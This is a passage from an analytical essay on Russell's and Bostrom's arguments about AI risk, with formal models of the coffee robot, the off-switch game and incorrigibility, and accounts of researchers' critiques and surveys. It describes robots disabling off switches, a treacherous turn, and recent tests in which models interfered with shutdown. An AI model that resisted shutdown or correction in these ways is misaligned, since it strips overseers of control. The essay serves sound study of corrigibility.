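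These differences make it hard to attribute any advantage *Human Compatible* had among researchers to its register. Researchers may have preferred it because they could accept its argument without believing that a single machine would suddenly take over. But those who found its forecast more plausible than Bostrom's also had a new reason to resist it, because Russell was criticising how they built systems.

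## The King Midas and coffee-robot stories as mathematics

Russell's two best-known illustrations are the stories of King Midas and the coffee robot. Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and starves. The robot, told to fetch coffee, disables its own off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if someone turns it off. Forum writers told similar stories. Russell's differ mainly in being easier for machine learning researchers to turn into models their field already uses, and these models make each story's assumptions clear.

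### Where the stories come from

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was already using fairy tales in 1959 to warn about automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and doesn't know how to stop it. He also retells "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's horror story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. In Wiener's own example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

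In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener retold both tales and concluded that magic gives people what they ask for, not what they intend. In the 1960 article, he put as much weight on speed. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, he wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The article appeared in *Science*, so part of the forum argument had been in a leading journal for decades. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (2013) pointed out the overlap.

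Yudkowsky's version, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is the "Outcome Pump", a wish-granting device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. He can't instruct the device in English, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also has a Regret Button and strongly avoids futures in which he presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him.

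Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in print in 2003, as a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Later versions often add an off switch. In Steven Poole's review of *Human Compatible* for *The Spectator*, the machine's makers forget to tell it when to stop, and it disables the switch so it can carry on.

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would be useful for building nests and keeping watch for the cat. One asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. Two or three stay behind to work on taming, and soon discover how difficult this is without an owl to practise on. The fable is a good summary of Bostrom's advice to researchers about what to do first, but it doesn't cover how an owl's goals might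 go wrong and contains little that can be calculated.

Russell used the Midas story in November 2014, in a discussion on the website Edge that *Superintelligence* had helped to prompt. The discussion began with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay that compared fears of an AI takeover to religion. In his contribution, *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell described the problem as one of optimising a function, then mentioned the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and Midas in a single sentence. Surveys of AI researchers later quoted the passage. The coffee robot appeared in his June 2016 article for *Scientific American*, in which he wrote that the robot might disable its off switch or even exterminate anyone likely to interfere.

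Both the professors and the forum writers relied on fiction. Yudkowsky's story is closer to mathematics than it looks, because the Outcome Pump maximises a function of one variable, distance. But he built the story around a time machine, and in 2024 he added a note saying that the example was about how much information a full description of human values would contain, not about an AI. Russell instead started with an optimiser, which his readers already knew how to analyse.

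Some LessWrong readers doubted that the genie stories fit real software. The post *Using computers to find a cure* describes a program that searches for a drug. A person writes a model of healthy and diseased cells and a formula for scoring results, and the program looks for the chemicals that score best. The post points out that this does not correspond to genies and wishes. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superintelligent system that seeks the fastest possible cure for cancer and gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. The LessWrong program could not do this, because it can vary only the chemicals in its model. Russell's argument applies to machines that can change things people care about.

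### King Midas as an optimisation problem

Russell claimed in 2014 that if a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them.

Suppose a machine divides 10 units of some resource between *x* and *y*, so that x + y = 10. People value both, and each extra unit of either is worth less to them than the one before. Let the true value be √x + √y. The best division is x = y = 5, which is worth 2√5, or about 4.47. If the designers tell the machine only to maximise *x*, it chooses x = 10 and y = 0, which is worth √10, or about 3.16. That is 29 per cent less than the best division.

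The table shows what happens if the machine starts at x = 1 and increases *x* gradually.

| x | y | Machine's objective (x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Up to x = 5, every gain on the machine's incomplete objective is also a gain for people. After that, the machine's score keeps rising while the true value falls. Someone who tested only a machine too weak to get past x = 5 would conclude that the objective was good.

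Russell's "often" is important because the loss depends on *x* and *y* competing for the same resource. If the machine could raise *x* without using anything that *y* needs, it would have no reason to change *y*.

The size of the loss depends on what people value. Suppose *x* is gold, *y* is food, and the true value is ln x + ln y. The even split is worth 3.22, but 9.99 units of gold and 0.01 of food are worth –2.30. The value falls without limit as either good approaches zero, so a machine that takes away the last of the food causes an unlimited loss, as in the Midas story. With square roots, the same machine and instructions lose people less than a third of the value.

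In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective leads to unlimited loss. Both were at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, and their paper begins with Midas. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a constraint limits how much of everything there can be at once. She gives a robot an objective that mentions only *J* of these attributes (*J* < *L*). The robot then changes the world step by step, and its objective either reaches a maximum or keeps rising without limit.

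Their first theorem says that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. The proof is short. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached a final state. They point out that this final state need not be bad, because the minimum of an attribute might be tolerable.

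The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Pick any level of value for the person, however low. The robot will eventually push her below it if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for her. In mathematical terms, the possible states that are at least as good as any given level form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own edges.
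- At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall low enough.

The robot's search method makes no difference, and neither does the choice of which attributes to include, so long as something is missing. Without the first condition the guarantee fails, because someone could construct an incomplete objective that avoids the damage. Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy it. Roughly, each further increase in an attribute must be worth less and less compared with the resources it uses, with that ratio eventually approaching zero. (The exact result also requires the value and the constraint to be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the resource cost of each attribute never to become negligible.)

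The square-root example has diminishing returns, but the damage is limited because *y* cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best outcome sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A system told to maximise only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, again a loss of 29 per cent. As in the table, the true value rises at first and then falls.

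They also prove that an incomplete objective can be safe, for example if the robot holds everything outside that objective constant. A robot that starts at *x* = 3 and *y* = 4 and must leave *y* alone can raise *x* to 6, which increases the true value from 3.73 to 4.45. But it is hard to tell a robot to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down.

Another remedy is for the person to check the robot regularly and change its objective or switch it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could wreck an attribute missing from its objective for a tiny gain on its own measure, and the person would have to stop it at once to be safe. The paper therefore assumes that the robot does not waste resources. The person can then put the attributes that currently matter most to her in the objective, let the robot work for a short time, and choose again. In the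 table, this means giving the robot *x* as its objective and stopping it at x = 5, which is the best possible outcome. The robot must leave her able to correct it and change the world slowly enough for her to respond, which Wiener worried in 1960 might not happen.

Yudkowsky had concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The second theorem, when its conditions hold, supports him if the wish is granted by something with unlimited power and nobody can revise it. But when people can watch and intervene, an objective covering only part of what they care about is enough to make steady progress.

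Russell makes a similar concession about self-driving cars. A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 180 miles an hour. With a speed limit added, it swerves through traffic and brakes as hard as it can. Eventually, he writes, the designers add enough considerations for it to drive roughly as a skilled person would. Simulators and test drivers reveal the mistakes, each of which does only local damage. Russell thinks this trial and error will fail for a superintelligent machine because the machine could affect the whole world and nobody would get a second try. One of his examples is a machine that reduces the acidity of the oceans with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

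The mathematics shows what happens if a powerful optimiser pursues an incomplete objective to the end, but it cannot settle whether Russell is right about the danger. Researchers who instead expect a long series of small, correctable errors can accept the theorems and still disagree with him.

### The coffee robot as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step to collect reward. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers use MDPs routinely, and the coffee story can be written as a very small one.

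The robot starts out switched on and without coffee. The story can end with the coffee delivered, for a reward of 1, or with the robot switched off, for a reward of 0. If the robot simply goes to fetch the coffee, a human switches it off on the way with probability *p*. Alternatively, it can first make this impossible, by disabling either the switch or the human. Suppose for now that doing so is free and always works. The expected rewards are:

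- Fetch the coffee and leave the switch alone: 1 – p
- Disable the switch or the human, then fetch the coffee: 1

Disabling the off switch is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if *p* is one in a million. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the coffee robot needs no survival instinct to do this, because its only reward is for the coffee.

Two of the assumptions are extreme. Real sabotage costs something and can fail, so suppose the designers subtract a penalty *c* from the robot's reward whenever it tries, and that with probability *q* the human notices and switches it off for certain. Disabling is then worth 1 – q – c, and it pays only if

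p > q + c.

If the human would otherwise switch the robot off 10 per cent of the time, an attempt to disable the switch fails 2 per cent of the time, and the penalty is 0.05, then disabling the switch yields 0.93 and leaving it alone yields 0.90, so the robot disables it. Raising the penalty to 0.10 lowers the value of disabling to 0.88, and the robot leaves the switch alone.

A suitable penalty solves the problem in this small model. Doing the same for a more capable machine is harder, partly because the penalty needed depends on the stakes. If success is worth *R* instead of 1, the machine does better by disabling the switch when p > q + c/R. With R = 100, the penalty of 0.10 that protected the switch in the coffee case is too small, because disabling the switch is worth 97.9 and leaving it alone is worth 90.

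The designers also have to define what they are penalising. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested giving the robot the goal of fetching the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell replies that the robot could instead surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. His loophole principle states that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write a rule that prevents it. Yudkowsky's Regret Button fails in the same way, because it penalises only futures in which the owner presses the button, and a future in which he dies first carries no penalty.

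Another idea is to give the robot a reward of *v*, instead of 0, for being switched off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth (1 – p) + pv, while disabling it is still worth 1. If *v* is below 1, the robot still gains by disabling the switch. If *v* is above 1, it gains by getting someone to press the switch, for instance by behaving alarmingly. It has no preference only when *v* is exactly 1. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 2015 workshop paper co-written by Yudkowsky had reached much the same point with a more general method, which at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The forum writers were therefore working on the mathematics of off switches before Russell's group published its model.

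Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence can be expressed using the inequality. In the model, the other things he values, which keep him from robbing banks, give him a large *c*. The coffee robot's *c* starts at zero because whoever wrote the model rewarded it only for coffee. The algebra doesn't show whether real machines will be like that, and Thorstad objects to more general power-seeking theorems on similar grounds. AI researchers argued publicly about this question in 2019.

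Russell's side can reply that either the designers must put a large *c* into the objective or the machine must learn it, and the Midas argument is that designers leave things out. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the coffee story depend on the Midas story, because a machine whose objective already gives enough weight to human authority has no reason to resist. In tests during 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down while they still had a task to finish, but that alone does not establish that they did so for the reason given in the coffee story.

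### The off-switch game

In the coffee model, the human presses the off switch at random with a fixed probability, so the robot learns nothing from the press. Russell's proposed machines instead treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence about what people want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who included Russell, built this into a model called the off-switch game. The robot is considering an action worth *u* to the human. It wants to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know *u*, and she does. It has three choices:

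- Act immediately, which gives her *u*.
- Switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- Propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or press the switch.

Write E for the average over the robot's beliefs. Acting is worth E[u] and switching itself off is worth 0, so without her the robot can do no better than max(E[u], 0). If it waits, a rational human allows the action when *u* is positive and presses the switch when *u* is negative. She therefore receives max(u, 0) whatever *u* turns out to be, and waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than *u* and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than either alternative:

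E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. This is a form of the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is whether she presses the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks that *u*, the value of its action to the human, is +10 with probability 0.6 and –10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 – 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. In Russell's example, Robbie can book Harriet a hotel whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from –40 to +60. Booking it immediately is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60 per cent chance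 that she agrees, and the hotels she would agree to are worth 30 on average.

The robot in this game has an objective but, unlike the coffee robot, lets people switch it off. It does so because it is uncertain about *u* and assumes the human will choose well. The switch carries no reward or penalty.

To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. In the example, she allows the good action with probability 1 – e and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

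0.6 × 10 × (1 – e) – 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 – 10e.

Waiting is worth more than the 2 the robot gets from acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If she is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better by ignoring her.

The limit of 0.4 equals the probability that the robot is wrong about the action, and the two match whenever the robot gives the good outcome a probability *r* of at least one half. Acting is then worth 20r – 10 and waiting is worth 10r – 10e, so waiting is better only when e < 1 – r. With equal stakes on each side, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to make a mistake than it is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good will therefore override a person who it thinks is wrong 6 per cent of the time.

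Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who rarely makes mistakes when the stakes are high. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². Let Δ be the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative, and let π(u) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *u*. Their result is

Δ = σ² E[π′] – |μ| Pr(C).

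Here π′ is how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises as *u* rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of listening to her. It is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when her choices depend more closely on what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The second term is larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows well enough what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

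Designers cannot fix this simply by making the robot more uncertain. The same paper shows that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Russell also points out that asking takes up Harriet's valuable time, so a robot that is nearly sure what she wants should sometimes not ask. In the example with a perfectly rational human, the robot stops asking once the interruption lowers her utility by more than 4.

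Later work generalised the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, part of a programme supported by Yudkowsky's institute, so people close to the forum writers were improving the Berkeley model within a year. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's preferences about a decision as messages to the robot. It again finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows she is irrational.

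*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot that learns preferences in this way is sure to shut down when it should. Among other things, the robot must be able to control its own shutdown and know what the human has observed, and the human must never ask for a shutdown when one isn't needed. The last condition would be hard to guarantee with real people.

### Robots that have learned enough, or learned the wrong thing

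Yudkowsky's main objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is uncertain about human preferences has a reason to listen to people while it can still learn from them. Once it has taken account of all the evidence it can get, it will act on its conclusions and treat a person reaching for the off switch as an obstacle, even if those conclusions are wrong and people need the switch to work.

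Under the condition *e* < 1 – *r*, the human error rate that the robot will tolerate approaches zero as the robot learns and *r* approaches 1. The robot could also learn about *u* without the switch, perhaps by reading or by watching people. If what it learns that way is wrong with probability *d*, this is worth 6 – 10*d* in the example, which is more than deferring is worth whenever *d* is smaller than *e*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

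Russell asks whether the robot will eventually stop deferring, and gives two possible answers, "yes and yes". The first yes is harmless because, if the robot began by giving some probability to Harriet's true preferences, it becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain. In the end it does what she would have done, and she never wants to switch it off.

A robot can learn the wrong objective if it rules out a person's true preferences from the start. Suppose Robbie the robot is certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but the true figure is 12 cents. More evidence will make him increasingly sure that the answer is 25 cents, because that is the closest value he considers possible. He will then behave like the old machines with fixed objectives, pursuing the wrong one. Similarly, a robot that protects the climate might turn the sky orange because it considered sea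 levels, rainfall and hurricanes but never considered that people care about the colour of the sky. Russell's solution is never to rule out any logically possible preference, though he knew of no working system that did this.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made this a central objection to the approach. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework in which a robot tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn, and the off-switch game is one example. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake in the robot's model of what people value removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

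A change to the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the action is really worth –10, but because of a programming error the robot believes it is worth either +10 or +2, with equal probability, so acting seems to be worth 6. Since the robot sees no chance that the action is harmful, it has nothing to gain from letting anyone stop it, and waiting for a human with error rate *e* seems to be worth 6(1 – *e*). Even if she is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, waiting seems to be worth 5.94, so the robot acts. It is uncertain about her preferences, as Russell recommends, but it gives no probability to the true value of –10.

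Russell and Carey largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about how much to rely on the robot's initial beliefs. Russell hopes that designers can make those beliefs broad enough to include whatever people turn out to want, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise tell designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. Carey replies that an off switch should still work when the designers have made a mistake. He would prefer a system that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small part, which people have checked, is correct. His paper also describes problems with the simple ways of building such a system.

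Carey's objection is the more serious one for anyone who wants to use the off-switch game as a safety guarantee. People need an off switch mainly for mistakes they did not foresee, but the proof that the robot will leave the switch alone assumes that the robot's beliefs already allow for those mistakes. The game does show that a machine with goals can still have a reason to accept correction, which the coffee story alone might lead a reader to doubt.

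## How AI researchers answered Superintelligence

Between 2014 and 2019 several AI researchers criticised *Superintelligence* in reviews, talks and magazine articles. Some disputed Bostrom's argument, some objected to his method because he had no data, and some thought a philosopher was the wrong person to make such claims about their field. Critics often mixed these complaints, though each calls for a different answer. If a famous computer scientist had published the same book, only the complaint about credentials would not have applied.

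### Ernest Davis on intelligence and power

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, focuses on the argument of *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). He calls the book's opening chapters, on the routes to superintelligence, the best survey of the material he has seen, but finds serious flaws in the rest.

Davis objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. He expects Bostrom to call this only a simplification, but he thinks the argument depends on it, because without it there is much less reason to expect machines to move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's point that Einstein and the village idiot are much closer in intelligence than a person and a mouse. Davis agrees, but says this doesn't show that a machine would get from the average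 person to Einstein quickly, since scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities that everyone shares.

Davis also doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if an elephant facing a mouse were the closer comparison.

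Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply calls the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions, but argues that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than the book makes. Bostrom never says that building a generally intelligent machine is easy, that intelligence can be infinite or that it makes a machine omnipotent. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent. Bostrom also says his equations are only illustrations.

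This reply is only partly fair to Davis. "Omnipotence" and "easy" are his words, but he had anticipated the point about simplification, and a footnote in his review allows for physical limits. An independent forum post, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, found no significant misrepresentation. It also suggested that Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speeds would have been stronger if it had treated intelligence as having several dimensions.

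Chalmers's version of the argument gives MIRI a better answer, because it needs only machines that get better at programming their successors, not a single measure of intelligence. The dispute is then about whether improvements in programming keep accelerating or repeatedly stall, and whether other reasoning abilities keep up. The forum post made much the same point, predicting a fast takeoff unless the abilities that matter for further progress meet an obstacle, but nobody had measured whether they do.

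Davis and MIRI also disagreed about speed. Davis argued that running a machine faster only saves time, since a machine ten times slower could do the same things in ten times as long. MIRI replied that saving time is what makes such a machine dangerous. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI conceded that some discoveries might have to wait for people to build equipment such as a particle accelerator.

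That concession could matter a great deal. If nine-tenths of a research project's time goes to thinking and one-tenth to waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, making the thinking a million times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster. That would be a large advantage over a rival, but far smaller than 115 years in an hour suggests.

### Whether ethics is easy to teach

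Davis thinks getting a machine to understand ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom argues that programmers would eventually have to define moral terms using basic machine operations, and compares the difficulty to that of computer vision. Davis replies that vision is a central problem in AI, and that Bostrom assumes researchers will solve it. He adds that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he sees no technical difficulty in getting a machine with that understanding to follow that morality.

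Davis proposes choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the machine can't manipulate their preferences. The machine would be told to do nothing that most of the group would have seriously disapproved of. He means this only as a minimum standard that would stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving people. He would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out its own.

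MIRI repeats Bostrom's point that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it. It adds that progress in ethics is harder to check than progress in vision, because people disagree about the answers and a machine with bad values may be just as capable. If programmers install Davis's rule early, they have to define "admirable" and "disapprove" themselves. If they wait until the machine understands these words, they need another way to keep it safe in the meantime.

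Davis was right, though, that machines could learn a lot about human ethics without anyone defining it in code. Language models later learned from text to describe people's moral views, and users now give them instructions in ordinary English. This weakens MIRI's point about definitions, but leaves open whether a much more capable machine would keep following the rule.

Davis is also confident that off switches would work. Engineers could give a robot a hidden device that cuts the power, or sets off a small grenade, when it receives a signal. The forum post lists several ways a superintelligence might get round this. It could behave well until it had built another machine without a switch, or until people depended on it too heavily to dare turn it off. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn again, and Davis's review doesn't address it.

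He still accepted that something can always go wrong, and he had no objection to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence. His model was the Asilomar guidelines, which biologists drew up for research on recombinant DNA. He thought such rules would not need to affect research in the foreseeable future, but they would still be stricter than Bostrom's main recommendation, which was more work on controlling superintelligent machines.

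### Bostrom at the 2016 AAAI conference

In 2016 Bostrom spoke in Phoenix at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who attended, calls Bostrom the conference's most controversial speaker in recent memory. On social media, Conitzer saw people complain that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open-mindedness, but Conitzer did not see them endorse Bostrom's ideas.

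On a panel afterward, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the talk had been "blissfully devoid of any data". The audience laughed in support, but Etzioni quickly acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem. If so, both Bostrom and his critics have reason to be less confident in their views.

Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. No ordinary test can rule out the treacherous turn Bostrom describes, but his account of takeoff speeds is easier to investigate. Researchers could measure how much a given amount of effort improves an AI system, and whether further improvements get harder or easier as the system gets better. The results might not hold near human level, but they would be better evidence than an equation without measurements.

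Moshe Vardi compared the talk to responding to Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA by immediately focusing on how people could abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, but said that although some present fears will turn out to be unfounded, there are surely also risks that nobody has noticed. The history of DNA research supports this. Detailed rules would have been premature in 1953, when Watson and Crick published, but biologists agreed on restrictions at Asilomar in 1975.

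Conitzer attributes the hostility partly to the field's history. Early AI researchers made extravagant promises, then found that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. Funding fell and the field's reputation suffered in what is known as an "AI winter", and later the same thing happened again. Researchers learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and many in machine learning stopped calling their work AI.

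Conitzer's more direct reason is that most AI researchers thought superintelligence would need several components that nobody yet had. Programmers had beaten human chess champions with special-purpose techniques of little use elsewhere, so researchers had learned not to read too much into a single success. But he admits that most of the field had also dismissed the line of research that led to deep learning, the methods behind the breakthroughs of the 2010s, so their sense of what was missing was not very reliable.

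Researchers who feared for the field's reputation might have avoided the subject even if they found Bostrom's argument sound, while those who thought essential components were missing had a reason to consider the danger remote. Conitzer knew the field well, and Dietterich commented on a draft of his article. But Conitzer held a grant from a Future of Life Institute programme that Elon Musk had funded, and he did not survey his colleagues about their motives.

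Other researchers were similarly impatient with long-term questions that year. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) reports that she watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often researchers stood up to insist that the talks cover only short-term issues. Conn worked for the Future of Life Institute, so she may have been especially alert to such remarks.

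Some researchers shared the objection to speculation but still took up the subject, treating the lack of data as a reason to change the method. In June 2016, Olah wrote on Google's research blog that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". His post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. He wanted to ground the concerns in real machine learning research.

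### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Etzioni also tried to supply some data of his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for significant and sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent:

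| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 92.5 per cent of the fellows who replied saw no foreseeable danger.

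He criticized the survey evidence in Bostrom's book. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe surveying four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, how soon superintelligence would follow, and how good or bad the long-run effects would be. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to a bad outcome.

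| Group | Invited | Replied | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 35% | 18% |
| Artificial General Intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figure of 31 per cent depends heavily on who replied. More than two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. The other two groups, whose members mostly did technical work, were less worried but still put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five.

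Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), pointing out that his survey did not mention danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised that Etzioni took this to mean he saw no threat. Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than the experts in his survey did, and his argument does not require it to be imminent. Dafoe and Russell add that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

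They also argue that the two surveys are consistent. In the most-cited group, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of reaching human level by 2050, and superintelligence an even chance of following within 30 years of that. Someone with those views would naturally have answered "more than 25 years" in 2016, and could still have assigned a substantial probability to disaster.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's results did not support his headline, but they made their own evidence sound stronger than it was. They wrote that Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, which the World Economic Forum published in December 2014, likewise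 introduced the results as a survey of the world's top-cited living AI scientists.

The people who refused to reply may have differed from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They personally emailed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers, too few to tell whether the two groups differed. Their letter to the most-cited authors also mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, which may have put off some sceptics. They collected the answers before the book came out, so the survey doesn't measure reactions to it.

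Etzioni's position was milder than his headline. He told Inverse, a news site, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but not an urgent problem. In a 2020 article, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he listed warning signs that general AI was close. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some of these have since arrived, at least in part. Driverless cars carry passengers in several cities, and language models do well on the language puzzles he had in mind. The list at least gave sceptics and believers something to watch for, which the argument about "the foreseeable horizon" had not.

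### Objections to Bostrom himself

Etzioni's article also quoted comments from the fellows. According to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, one called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI. In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison, both publicly and in an email to Bostrom, who accepted the apology. Etzioni said he and his critics agreed that people should avoid personal attacks and assess AI risk with data, but still differed on many details.

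*Review of Superintelligence* (2016), a blog post by a machine learning researcher, makes a more measured version of the complaint. The author worries that the public takes the book to be about machine learning and quotes it "as gospel", although Bostrom is a philosopher. His credentials are a fair concern when he judges how hard AI systems will be to improve, since this depends on technical knowledge that most readers can't check. They matter much less for the orthogonality thesis, because readers can examine its premises themselves.

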